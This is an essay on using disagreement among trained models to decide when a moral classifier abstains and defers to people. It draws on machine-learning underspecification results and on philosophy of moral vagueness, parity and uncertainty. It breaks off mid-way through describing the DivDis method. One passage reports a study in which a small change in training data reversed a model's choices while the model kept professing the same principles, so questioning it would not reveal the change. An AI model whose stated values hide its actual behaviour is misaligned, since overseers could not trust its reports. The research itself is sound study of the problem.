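# Disagreement among trained models as a signal to abstain on hard moral cases

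## How several models can fit the same moral judgments and disagree on a new case

A machine-learning model can learn to give moral verdicts by training on many cases that people have judged, until its verdicts match theirs. It will then give a verdict on any case, including cases unlike those people judged. One proposal for making such a system safer is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. The system answers if the models agree; otherwise it withholds a verdict (abstention) and usually passes the case to a person (deferral). Engineers already use ensembles to catch inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Using them for moral judgments also assumes that models disagree on cases that are morally hard, and not just on cases that are unlike the training data.

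Each training example pairs a description of a case with a label such as "wrong" or "acceptable". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training repeatedly runs the labelled cases through the model, measures how far its verdicts are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep some labelled cases out of training and use these held-out cases to check that the model has learned something more general than the answers to its training cases.

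The labels record verdicts without reasons. The same verdicts may fit several principles, and the labels don't specify which one a model should apply to new cases. Developers can supply reasons separately. *MoralReason* (2025) added utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning to 680 ambiguous, human-annotated moral scenarios. Models trained toward the utilitarian or the deontological framework also applied it to scenarios outside their training data.

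### The letters example

Suppose the labelled cases include several thousand about reading someone's private letters. Annotators labelled the reading wrong when the reader had no permission, and in all those cases it also hurt the writer, because a secret came out or a friendship ended. They labelled it acceptable when the reader had permission, and in those cases the writer came to no harm. The new case concerns the letters of a person who died a century ago and left no heirs. Nobody gave permission or can give it now, but the reading also hurts nobody if only the living can be hurt.

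| Case | Permission | Writer hurt | Label | Function based on harm | Function based on permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters read in secret | No | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Letters read by invitation | Yes | No | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Letters of a writer a century dead | No | No | None | Acceptable | Wrong |

Both functions score 100% on the labelled cases, and so do two others. Two yes-or-no features make four combinations, and the labels cover only two of them. Each of the other two could be labelled either way, so four functions fit: reading is wrong if it hurts someone, wrong if it lacks permission, wrong if either holds, or wrong only if both do. Two of the four classify reading the century-old letters as wrong, and two do not. The number of functions that fit grows very fast as features are added. With *k* such features and labels on *m* of the 2ᵏ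 combinations, it is 2 to the power (2ᵏ − *m*). Ten features and labels on 500 combinations therefore leave 2⁵²⁴ functions.

More labels of the same kind do not help, since even a million further cases in which harm occurs exactly when permission is missing would eliminate none of the four functions. A case in which a writer gave permission and was hurt anyway would eliminate two, but the other two would still disagree about the dead writer's letters. The harm and "either" functions remain if annotators call that reading wrong, and the permission and "both" functions remain if they call it acceptable. Without some other reason to discard functions, only a judgment on the letters themselves, or on a case with the same features, can settle the disagreement.

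### The near-optimal set

The formal version needs three ingredients: a class *F* of functions that the model could compute, a distribution *p* from which the labelled cases come, and a loss ℓ that scores each verdict against its label. The risk of a function is its average loss on that distribution:

L(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], for cases x and labels y drawn from p.

The near-optimal set at tolerance ε is then

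N(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define the "ε-optimal set" this way in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. If the loss is 1 for a mistaken verdict and 0 for a correct one, risk is the error rate, and ε = 0.02 admits every function that errs on at most 2% of cases. Other authors call the set the version space when the fit is exact, or the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The details of the definition vary. For example, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures tolerance from the error of a reference model on test data and leaves the choice of ε to the application.

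A case is data-underdetermined when two functions in N(ε) give different verdicts on it. Any given pair of these functions can disagree on at most 2ε of cases from the training distribution, because each has an error rate of at most ε and at least one must contradict the label wherever they disagree. If ε is 2%, they can disagree on at most 4% of these cases. This limit does not apply outside the training distribution, where the two could disagree on every case.

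Taken literally, this definition includes too many functions. Reversing the verdict of any function in the set on one case that practically never appears in the training distribution does not change its risk, so the altered function also belongs to the set, provided *F* is rich enough to contain it. Every unusual case is then data-underdetermined, including ones that no reasonable person would hesitate over. To avoid this, the definition should count only functions that training might produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, build this restriction into their definition, which calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar risk.

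### Evidence that accidents of training decide

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They retrained the same model many times, changing only something small, usually the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. After confirming that the copies performed alike on held-out data, they ran stress tests, using inputs chosen to expose what each copy relied on. The copies' results on these tests varied, whereas misleading training data alone should have made them all fail in the same way.

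Their simplest demonstration has the same structure as the letters case. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and D fit equally well but forecast peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

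The larger experiments used real classifiers, including fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image model at the time. All fifty scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, but pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the images. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51% (against 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object). This is rather weak evidence of rival rules, because accuracy on ObjectNet had dropped to 26%, and models that are mostly wrong can disagree simply by making different mistakes.

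In tests on the language model BERT, a hundred copies were trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between the gender a copy associated with each profession and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A copy's accuracy barely predicted how strongly it relied on gender stereotypes.

None of these tasks was moral, and none of the classifier experiments was designed so that two known rules would fit the training data equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed such an experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. One possible rule was that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other was that they nested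 properly. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, they fell into clusters, some following the counting rule and others the nesting rule. For models with two or three layers, the training settings and random seed determined which rule they followed. Some one-layer models classified the new strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that fails on half of the negative training examples and that the models did not apply to those examples. A model can therefore be right about every familiar kind of case and still treat new ones by a rule that no one would have anticipated.

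The text a large language model is trained on before any labelled cases also influences how it judges a new one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy's answers favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second's took more pro-American positions on political questions.

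In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a conflict of principles. Their models learned to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world from 8,192 examples in which a charter of fair-allocation rules always favoured the cheapest crew. When the charter and the lowest price later favoured different crews, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the experimenters replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with unambiguous ones favouring the opposite motive, the first model's charter-following fell to 13% and the second's choice of the cheapest crew fell to 46%. In ordinary conversation the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed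 the change. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single training run, but effects this large are hard to attribute to noise. They suggest that a few dozen or a few hundred well-chosen labels can settle a question that thousands of others leave open, and that a few careless ones could settle it wrongly.

The random seed may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in seed. They found that the larger models' predictions became similar again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. They measured next-word predictions, which are quite different from moral verdicts, and even these converged less reliably for rarer words and content words.

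### Why a learned model does not settle new cases

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that no set of rules can capture what virtue requires. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes give a result that their own author thinks is wrong. He drew on Wittgenstein's example of a person who learns to "add 2", writes the series correctly as far as 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Any finite run of correct behaviour fits more than one way of going on. In McDowell's account, a human pupil can go on correctly after a few examples and some talk because of a background of common human nature and shared responses. A neural network faces the same problem, even though it also learns from examples and nobody writes its rules down. Once trained, it is a fixed function that a computer applies mechanically, and its training labels never contained the background that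 carries a pupil from old cases to new ones. A language model may have picked up a good deal of that background from human writing, but how much is an empirical question that a high score on held-out cases does not answer. McDowell still thought that people are entitled to their confidence that others will go on as expected, and that a hard case can have a correct answer even when argument fails to convince everyone. His claim that virtue cannot be codified remains disputed. Some philosophers think it could be codified in rules that state what counts for or against an act without fixing the overall verdict.

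### The case for asking

A system that runs a single model might return "acceptable" for the century-old letters. The annotators' judgments do not imply that verdict, because another model, trained on the same judgments and just as accurate, returns "wrong". The two models differ because of a random seed, a setting someone chose for convenience, or the mix of text in an earlier stage of training. The verdict can also depend on which cases people happened to label, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out for scores that predict reoffending. None of these factors affects whether it is wrong to read the letters. The system's answer looks like an extension of human judgment, but on this case it is closer to a coin toss. People are available to consider the case itself, so the system should withhold its verdict and ask them.

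The same concern applies outside ethics. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Barocas, a "crisis of justifiability." If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant, the applicant has grounds to question the refusal. A moral verdict seems to need justification at least as much as a loan decision does.

Some functions in the near-optimal set may deserve more credence than others, since training tends to favour simple functions and simplicity is often a good guide. Lee and colleagues argue, however, that the labelled data alone give no sufficient reason to prefer one member of the set to another. That seems a little too strong as a general claim about learning, because nobody could generalise without some preference among functions. It looks right in the letters case, where harm and permission are about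 equally simple. Simplicity also depends on details such as the number of layers in a model, which would be a strange basis for deciding a question about privacy. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found that a standard penalty on large weights pushed two-layer models toward nesting and three-layer models toward counting.

Another response is to choose among the functions instead of abstaining. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements from the application until the unsuitable predictors drop out. They warn that averaging the predictors is not guaranteed to work, since some of them may be bad. In the letters case, an average would only hide an even split. Lee and colleagues choose by asking for labels where their functions disagree. In their example, every training picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert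 shows which of two classifiers relies on the animal and which on the background. For moral cases, the extra requirements have to come from people, so choosing well also requires asking them, and their answers can become training data.

The argument gives a good reason to ask for guidance when models disagree, but a much weaker reason to answer when they agree, because models can share a bias. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming. For between 50% and 73% of the deliberately incomplete task descriptions in one benchmark, a language model's ten attempts all produced programs that behaved the same way, so the outputs gave no sign that the description had left a question open. Similarly, an ensemble whose members all based their judgments on harm would not flag the case of the century-old letters. A later section discusses the assumptions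 under which agreement does provide a guarantee.

Disagreement among models shows only that the labels and training did not determine the verdict. People asked about the dead writer's letters might say immediately, and almost unanimously, that anyone may read them. The case would then be data-underdetermined but not morally hard.

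## Deciding which moral cases should be flagged

The dead writer's letters might be easy to judge after some thought, so a designer has to decide what a flag should identify. "Uncertain" covers at least five kinds of case, and a test that finds one kind can miss another completely.

| Kind of case | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-underdetermined | The century-old letters, when harm and missing permission always coincide in the labels | Train several models that fit the labels and compare their verdicts |
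| Contested: informed people divide | A parent reading a teenager's messages | Ask many people separately and count |
| Has an answer that nobody yet knows | Whether the dead can be harmed, if there is an undiscovered truth about it | No direct test; see whether new facts or arguments move people who are undecided |
| Indeterminate: no verdict is determinately correct | Perhaps looking away from a toddler in a park for thirty seconds | Give a moral argument that there is no correct verdict |
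| Only unfamiliar | Ordinary snooping described in technical jargon | Measure distance from the training data, then reword the case and compare verdicts |

A case can be of several kinds at once. It is morally hard if it is contested, indeterminate, or has an answer that is difficult to know. It can also be data-underdetermined or unfamiliar, but these properties depend on the training data and don't make it morally hard.

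Contested cases have the simplest test, which is to count how people judge them, but even that takes some care. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts that users of a Reddit forum had given on 135 everyday dilemmas. They measured controversy as the minority's share of the verdicts, from 0 to 0.5, and separately measured how many comments on each side expressed certainty. The second measure is useful because an even split can come from two confident camps or from many unsure people.

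Most training sets have far fewer verdicts per case. If people split 70 to 30 on a case, three independent annotators will agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the case will then look settled. Annotators also need to judge independently. When Chen and colleagues showed participants how the forum had split, 15.9% changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% of a control group.

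### Being unsure and having no answer

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argued that it is a mistake to infer, as people often do, that a question has no right answer because nobody can settle it. Someone who still finds the arguments about abortion evenly matched after long thought can claim to be uncertain without giving any further reason. But uncertainty is compatible with there being an answer, whereas "it is neither true nor false that abortion is wrong" is a third position on abortion. To defend it, the person needs grounds for thinking that no decisive reason exists, beyond having failed to find one.

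Those grounds have to come from the subject itself. Dworkin ranked Picasso above Braque, but he denied that either Picasso or Beethoven was the greater artist, and also that they were exactly equal. He argued that artistic achievement is a response to a tradition, and that only rough comparisons are possible across traditions. He admitted that this would not convince everyone. Similarly, we need a moral theory to decide whether there was a right answer for Antigone, who buried her brother against the king's order. A utilitarian must think there was one, even if nobody can now work it out, so anyone who denies that there was one has already rejected utilitarianism.

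The same argument applies to an onlooker. Suppose one person thinks abortion is wicked, another thinks it isn't, and a third thinks the question has no answer. The onlooker needs as strong an argument to side with the third as with either of the others, and their disagreement doesn't provide one.

The distinction between "uncertain" and "no right answer" matters in practice because uncertainty is a reason for caution. Dworkin's example is the Catholic argument that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, since a mistake would be terrible. That argument has no force for someone convinced that the question has no right answer. A system that reported "no right answer" when it should have reported "uncertain" could therefore make its users less careful than they should be.

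One way to reply to Dworkin is to give the positive reason he asked for. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, points out that moral words are vague in the way "bald" and "tall" are. Drawing 5,000 millilitres of someone's blood for a test is wrong, so drawing 4,999 also seems wrong, and repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that drawing one millilitre is wrong. A natural way out is to accept that "wrong" has no sharp boundary and that some amounts in the middle are neither determinately wrong nor determinately permissible. This looks like a good reason to expect indeterminacy in cases that lie along a scale, but it helps much less with the letters, where the disagreement is over which principle to apply.

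Another, more practical reply is that Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, decides cases alone and doesn't need to persuade anybody. Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013) concedes that Dworkin may be right in theory but calls this "largely beside the point". I think this reply succeeds for the design of a system, though it doesn't refute Dworkin's argument.

 A contested question may well have a right answer, and the people affected still need a way of deciding it that they can accept.

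### Hart's penumbra

H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) describes a related problem in law. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that in the penumbra a judge cannot deduce the decision from the rule and has to consider what the law ought to be. Whether a case falls in the penumbra has little to do with how familiar it is, since everyone knows what roller skates are.

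Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Dworkin went further in *No Right Answer?*, rejecting arguments from vagueness, legal positivism and controversy that were meant to show that hard legal cases lack right answers.

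He did accept that some theories of law would, if true, produce such gaps. Positivism in its simplest form recognises only officials' past decisions as legal reasons, and often no past decision bears on the case. A model trained on labels alone is in a similar position, because it has only past verdicts to go on. No past verdict covers the century-old letters, but it doesn't follow that no moral reasons bear on them. A person can consider what privacy is for, or what the writer would have wanted, even if no annotator ever labelled a case that depended on either.

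### Borderline cases and ideal judges

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. Schoenfield argues that if moral truths are part of the basic structure of the world, independent of what anyone thinks, and if moral vagueness exists, then the vagueness is in the world itself. It would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

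Schoenfield's argument against locating moral vagueness in language bears on the use of annotators. In her example, a couple agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they calculate from it that the word applies. This would be a sensible way to settle whether someone is "bald", but it seems absurd as a way to settle what the couple may do. Schoenfield allows that other people's verdicts might count as testimony, although philosophers dispute how much weight moral testimony deserves. On this view, annotators' labels can at most be evidence about what is wrong, and collecting more of them does not by itself settle a borderline case.

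She also rejects the theory that vagueness is a kind of ignorance about where a sharp boundary lies. On the best-known version, we don't know where the boundary lies because small changes in a word's use shift its meaning, so the anthropologist example applies here too. Both rejected positions still have defenders. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that the practical role of "wrong" could keep its meaning stable while leaving open which of many precise properties it refers to. This view requires believing in a great many precise moral properties, which Sud admits may not be attractive. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the ignorance theory against recent objections. If Hawthorne is right, Darryl's case has an answer that is hard to know, and it belongs in a different row of the table.

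In *Ethical Disagreement, Ethical Objectivism and Moral Indeterminacy* (1994), Russ Shafer-Landau argued that fully informed and rational people might disagree even if there are objective moral truths, because some moral questions have no uniquely correct answer. He also saw a difficulty with this, which Vasile examines at length in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy* (2010). Such people would presumably notice that the question had no uniquely correct answer, and would agree about that. For someone who believes in independent moral facts, the sign of indeterminacy would then be ideal judges agreeing that no verdict is best.

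Shafer-Landau noted that constructivists can explain indeterminacy in another way. They hold that the responses of idealised agents create moral truths, so a case is indeterminate if those agents would not agree on a verdict. This theory gives the most support to inferring indeterminacy from disagreement, but it requires the agents to be informed and rational. Copies of a neural network that differ in their random seed are not agents of that kind. Nobody can describe ideal moral reasoning in enough detail to check what idealised agents would conclude. As Vasile reports, Shafer-Landau conceded that the dispute over whether such agents would still disagree usually comes down to a test of intuitions.

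### Options on a par

Some choices are hard even though no boundary is in question. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives an example. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, but the person still doesn't judge it better than the sorbet. So the original desserts weren't equally tasty either, because improving one of two equally tasty desserts would make it better than the other.

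The two might be incomparable, but Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". She also gives a second argument that such items are comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter. If that painter improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step seems able to make the pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the blood example relies on the vagueness of "wrong". The objection seems strong, but it does not affect the dessert argument.

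The obvious objection to the dessert argument is that the person may be unsure which dessert tastes better. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them. This answer is less convincing for moral cases, because nobody has that kind of authority over whether an act is wrong. Chang also claims that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. Others, including John Broome, explain hard comparisons by indeterminacy. Chang replies that if it were indeterminate what to do, an arbitrary choice would always be rational, which fails to explain why the choice is hard.

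A designer can test whether two options are tied by adding a small advantage to one of them. Suppose an archivist must either publish a dead writer's letters or keep them sealed, and people find neither option better. The designer could add a modest grant for the archive if the letters are published. If the options were tied, the grant should settle the matter, so if people remain undecided, the options were not tied.

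An ensemble can show the same pattern. For example, one model might score publishing at 6 and sealing at 4, while another scores publishing at 4 and sealing at 6. If we add 0.5 to both models' scores for publishing, they still disagree about which option is better. But the result would be the same if one model were mistaken, so the test can rule out a tie but can't distinguish parity from ignorance or indeterminacy.

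### Uncertainty about facts and about principles

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what morality requires given the facts. For example, an archivist could settle the factual question of whether a dead writer left any heirs by tracing every relative, but would still face the moral question of whether the dead have a claim to privacy.

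A simple check is to add the missing facts to the case description. If people and models then agree, the system needed information and might not have needed ethical review. Whether a case counts as factual or moral depends partly on one's moral theory. For a utilitarian, even Antigone's dilemma is largely a factual question about consequences, but someone who believes duties can conflict could know all the consequences and still be unsure.

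MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose handling the two kinds of uncertainty in similar ways. Where theories' values can be measured on a common scale, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σᵢ p(Tᵢ) · Vᵢ(A)

Here p(Tᵢ) is the person's confidence in theory Tᵢ, and Vᵢ(A) is the value of option A under that theory. The result can differ sharply from following the most likely theory. A paper published by the Happier Lives Institute describes a "Jackson case", in which a person has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in its rival. Each theory's best option is terrible under the other, and a third option is almost as good as the best under both.

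The archivist could be in this position. Suppose publishing the letters is best under one theory and terrible under the other, burning them is the reverse, and sealing them is nearly as good as the best option under both. If the best option is worth 10, sealing 9 and the terrible option −100, publishing has an expected value of −43.9, burning −46.1 and sealing 9. A majority vote would still choose publishing, because it counts only each theory's top option, regardless of how bad the others are.

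Critics of this approach doubt that the values of rival theories can be put on one scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that this is sometimes impossible and offer other rules for those cases. Applying the formula to an ensemble raises another problem, because the share of models that return a given verdict is not a credence in a moral theory. In the letters example, two of the four functions that fit the labels classify the reading as wrong. Training ten more copies of the harm-based function would change that share without giving anyone a reason to be more confident that only harm matters.

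### Why disagreement among models does not show indeterminacy

Dworkin's point about onlookers applies with more force to an ensemble. People who disagree about abortion at least have reasons that an onlooker can examine, whereas the models may disagree about the letters only because of a gap in the labels. Adding the missing labels may remove the disagreement without changing whether reading the letters is wrong, or whether the question has an answer at all. The models' disagreement is therefore a poor candidate for moral indeterminacy.

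Another problem is that each of the four functions can only return "wrong" or "acceptable". Disagreement among them is supposed to support the view that a case has no answer, but none of them can return that verdict. Adding a third label would allow models to learn when annotators thought a question had no answer. That would be better evidence, though still only evidence of what the annotators thought.

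Agreement is equally unreliable as a sign that an answer exists. Suppose annotators label 1,000 cases like Darryl's, with times spread evenly at random between zero and 300 seconds, and all of them switch from "acceptable" to "wrong" at 40 seconds. If each model learns a single cutoff that fits every label, the models can disagree only between the longest time labelled acceptable and the shortest labelled wrong. That gap averages about 0.6 seconds, and about 0.06 seconds with 10,000 labels. But if cases in some range, say from 20 to 60 seconds, really are borderline, that range stays the same width however many labels the annotators provide, and the models will agree on nearly all the cases in it.

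### When to ask a person

A case can be familiar or unfamiliar, and morally easy or hard. These four combinations call for different responses, even though two of them might receive the same score on a single measure of uncertainty.

| | Clear | Contested or otherwise hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Reading a flatmate's letters in secret to find gossip. Do not ask, apart from spot checks. | A parent reading a teenager's messages. Ask, because people divide. |
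| **Unfamiliar** | The same sort of snooping, described in technical vocabulary. Reword it first; ask if the system still cannot classify it reliably. | The letters of a writer a century dead. Ask, because the labels leave the verdict open and people may find it hard too. |

The case of the flatmate's letters resembles thousands of labelled cases, and hardly anyone would hesitate over it. Asking people about every such case would waste their time and probably teach them to approve flagged cases without reading them. Occasional checks are still worthwhile, since models that agree can share a mistake.

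The teenager's messages are harder for an ensemble to catch. The training data may contain many such cases, with annotators divided 60 to 40. If the developers keep only the majority label, every model can learn to answer "acceptable" with confidence. If they keep all the labels, every model can learn to predict about a 60% chance of "acceptable". Either way the models agree, so measuring their disagreement misses a case that divides people. The system should ask, because otherwise it takes one side of a dispute on behalf of people who have not accepted that side. Asking one more annotator would add little. It makes more sense to find out whether the teenager is in danger, and then leave the decision to the parent or whoever is responsible for setting a policy.

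Some cases are morally clear but described in unfamiliar terms. Suppose a report says that someone "performed a logical extraction of a cohabitant's message store without delegated access rights", meaning that he copied his flatmate's messages without permission and read them. Models trained on ordinary descriptions might well disagree about the report's wording. Until the system can reliably reword it, asking a person is the safe choice, because the system may have misread the description and anyone who knows the jargon can resolve the matter in seconds. The flag is a success if its purpose is to catch likely errors, but a false alarm if disagreement is supposed to detect moral difficulty.

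The century-old letters belong in the last cell only provisionally, since people may turn out to agree about them, though a similar case suggests otherwise. Franz Kafka, who died in 1924, left instructions for his friend Max Brod to burn his papers unread. Brod published many of them instead, and people still argue about whether he should have. The system should still ask about the letters, since it cannot predict how people will respond.

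The people it asks might conclude that there is no correct verdict, but the archivist would still have to decide what to do with the box. Dworkin imagined Congress ordering a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If the agency in charge concluded that neither was greater, it would have to choose on other grounds, such as which statue would do more for public appreciation of the arts. The archivist could likewise consider which choice can be reversed later, which favours keeping the letters sealed over burning or publishing them.

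## Building a set of models that can disagree

An ensemble can flag the century-old letters only if one member returns "wrong" and another returns "acceptable". Four functions fit the labels in that example, but training five models may produce the same function five times. The table lists the main ways to build an ensemble of M members.

| Method | What varies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the training cases | M trainings, M runs per new case |
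| Resampled data | Which labelled cases each model sees | M trainings, M runs |
| Sampling a Bayesian posterior | All the weights | Very high for large networks |
| Laplace approximation | Weights close to one trained solution | One training plus some extra calculation, M cheap draws |
| Dropout at test time | Which parts of one network are switched off | One training, M runs |
| New final layers on a pretrained model | The final layer | Little more than one model |
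| DivDis | Final layers, trained to differ on unlabelled cases | About twice the usual cost per training step |
| Panel of language models | Developer, data and training method | No training, M runs |
| Repeated samples from one language model | The random choice of words | No training, M runs |

### Different seeds and different data

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe. Start M networks from different random weights, and train each on all the labelled cases in its own random order. Use a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the usual log loss. Then average the results:

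p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" suggests five networks by default, with an optional step that also trains them on slightly altered inputs. A system that abstains on disagreement has to keep the separate predictions as well as their average, because five models that all give "wrong" a probability of 0.6 have the same average as three that give it 1 and two that give it 0.

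Bagging, an older method, trains each model on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. It doesn't help with the letters either, because harm still coincides with missing permission in every resample. Bagging can help when the answer to a question depends on a few labels. If a single labelled case separates harm from permission, about 37% of the models are trained without it, and their verdicts may differ from the rest. With three such cases, only about 5% of the models miss them all. A designer could use this kind of disagreement to spot verdicts that depend on one or two annotations.

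### Bayesian networks and their priors

A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Write w for the weights and D for the labelled data. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

and the prediction for a new case x averages over all the settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

The prior p(w) is the probability of a setting before any data arrive, and the posterior p(w | D) is its probability afterwards. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it.

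Markov chain Monte Carlo moves randomly through the weight settings, visiting each region about in proportion to its posterior probability. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) explains that this method scales poorly. The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. The distribution is wider in directions where a change barely raises the loss. This takes much less computation, but every draw comes from the neighbourhood of one solution. If that solution relies on harm, most of the draws probably will too.

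Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Leaving it on afterwards makes each run a little different, and some researchers treat the runs as draws from a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation because a sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the data, and developers often fix the dropout rate without using the data. They find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

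Even an exact posterior depends on its prior. In the letters example, all four functions fit every label, so the labels can't change their relative probabilities and only the prior matters. Suppose the prior gives 0.4 each to the harm and permission functions and 0.1 each to "either" and "both". The posterior probability that reading the dead writer's letters is wrong is then 0.5 (permission plus "either"). If the prior instead gives 0.9 to harm, 0.08 to permission and 0.01 to each of the others, the probability is 0.09.

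A real network's prior comes from its design. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. 2⁶⁴ functions fit those 64 combinations, and a learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64. To estimate the prior, they drew random weights many times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. When they drew the starting weights from a wider distribution, the bias toward simple functions weakened and the trained networks learned more complex ones.

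Mingard and colleagues also report that ordinary training finds each function roughly as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. If this holds for moral classifiers, sampling from a more faithful posterior instead of varying the random seed should produce mostly the same functions.

### Simplicity bias

An ensemble contains only the kinds of functions its training method tends to find, which are usually simple ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this tendency can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. All four network designs used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions, even though a network trained on the photographs alone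 reached 95.4% accuracy.

On another dataset, networks relied on a simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and ignored more complex features that could predict all of them. Combining independently trained networks into an ensemble improved the predictions somewhat, but the ensemble still ignored every complex feature.

The same thing could happen with the letters. Suppose the case descriptions usually mention harm outright ("she was humiliated"), while a reader has to work out permission from who gave what to whom. Harm is then easier to learn, and the model from every seed may learn it. The models would then agree about the dead writer's letters, and the ensemble would not flag them. Training more models could fix this, but it may take many runs. If one run in a hundred produces a model that has learned the permission function, an ensemble of five has a 95% chance of containing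 no such model, and the designer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

It is hard to know how often this happens with moral cases. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one feature was much simpler than the others, but in the parentheses experiment described earlier, where the two rules were closer in difficulty, different seeds did learn different rules. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has lacked a general, rigorous definition of a "feature", which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can yet calculate which of two moral principles would be simpler for a large language model to learn.

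### DivDis: training models to differ

A designer can train models to differ, rather than hoping that random seeds will produce different functions. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, presents a method for this called DivDis. It needs unlabelled examples of the new cases as well as the original labelled ones.

1. Build one network with N separate final layers, called heads. The heads share everything below them, and each gives its own verdict.
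2. At each training step, run a batch of labelled cases and a batch of unlabelled ones through the network.
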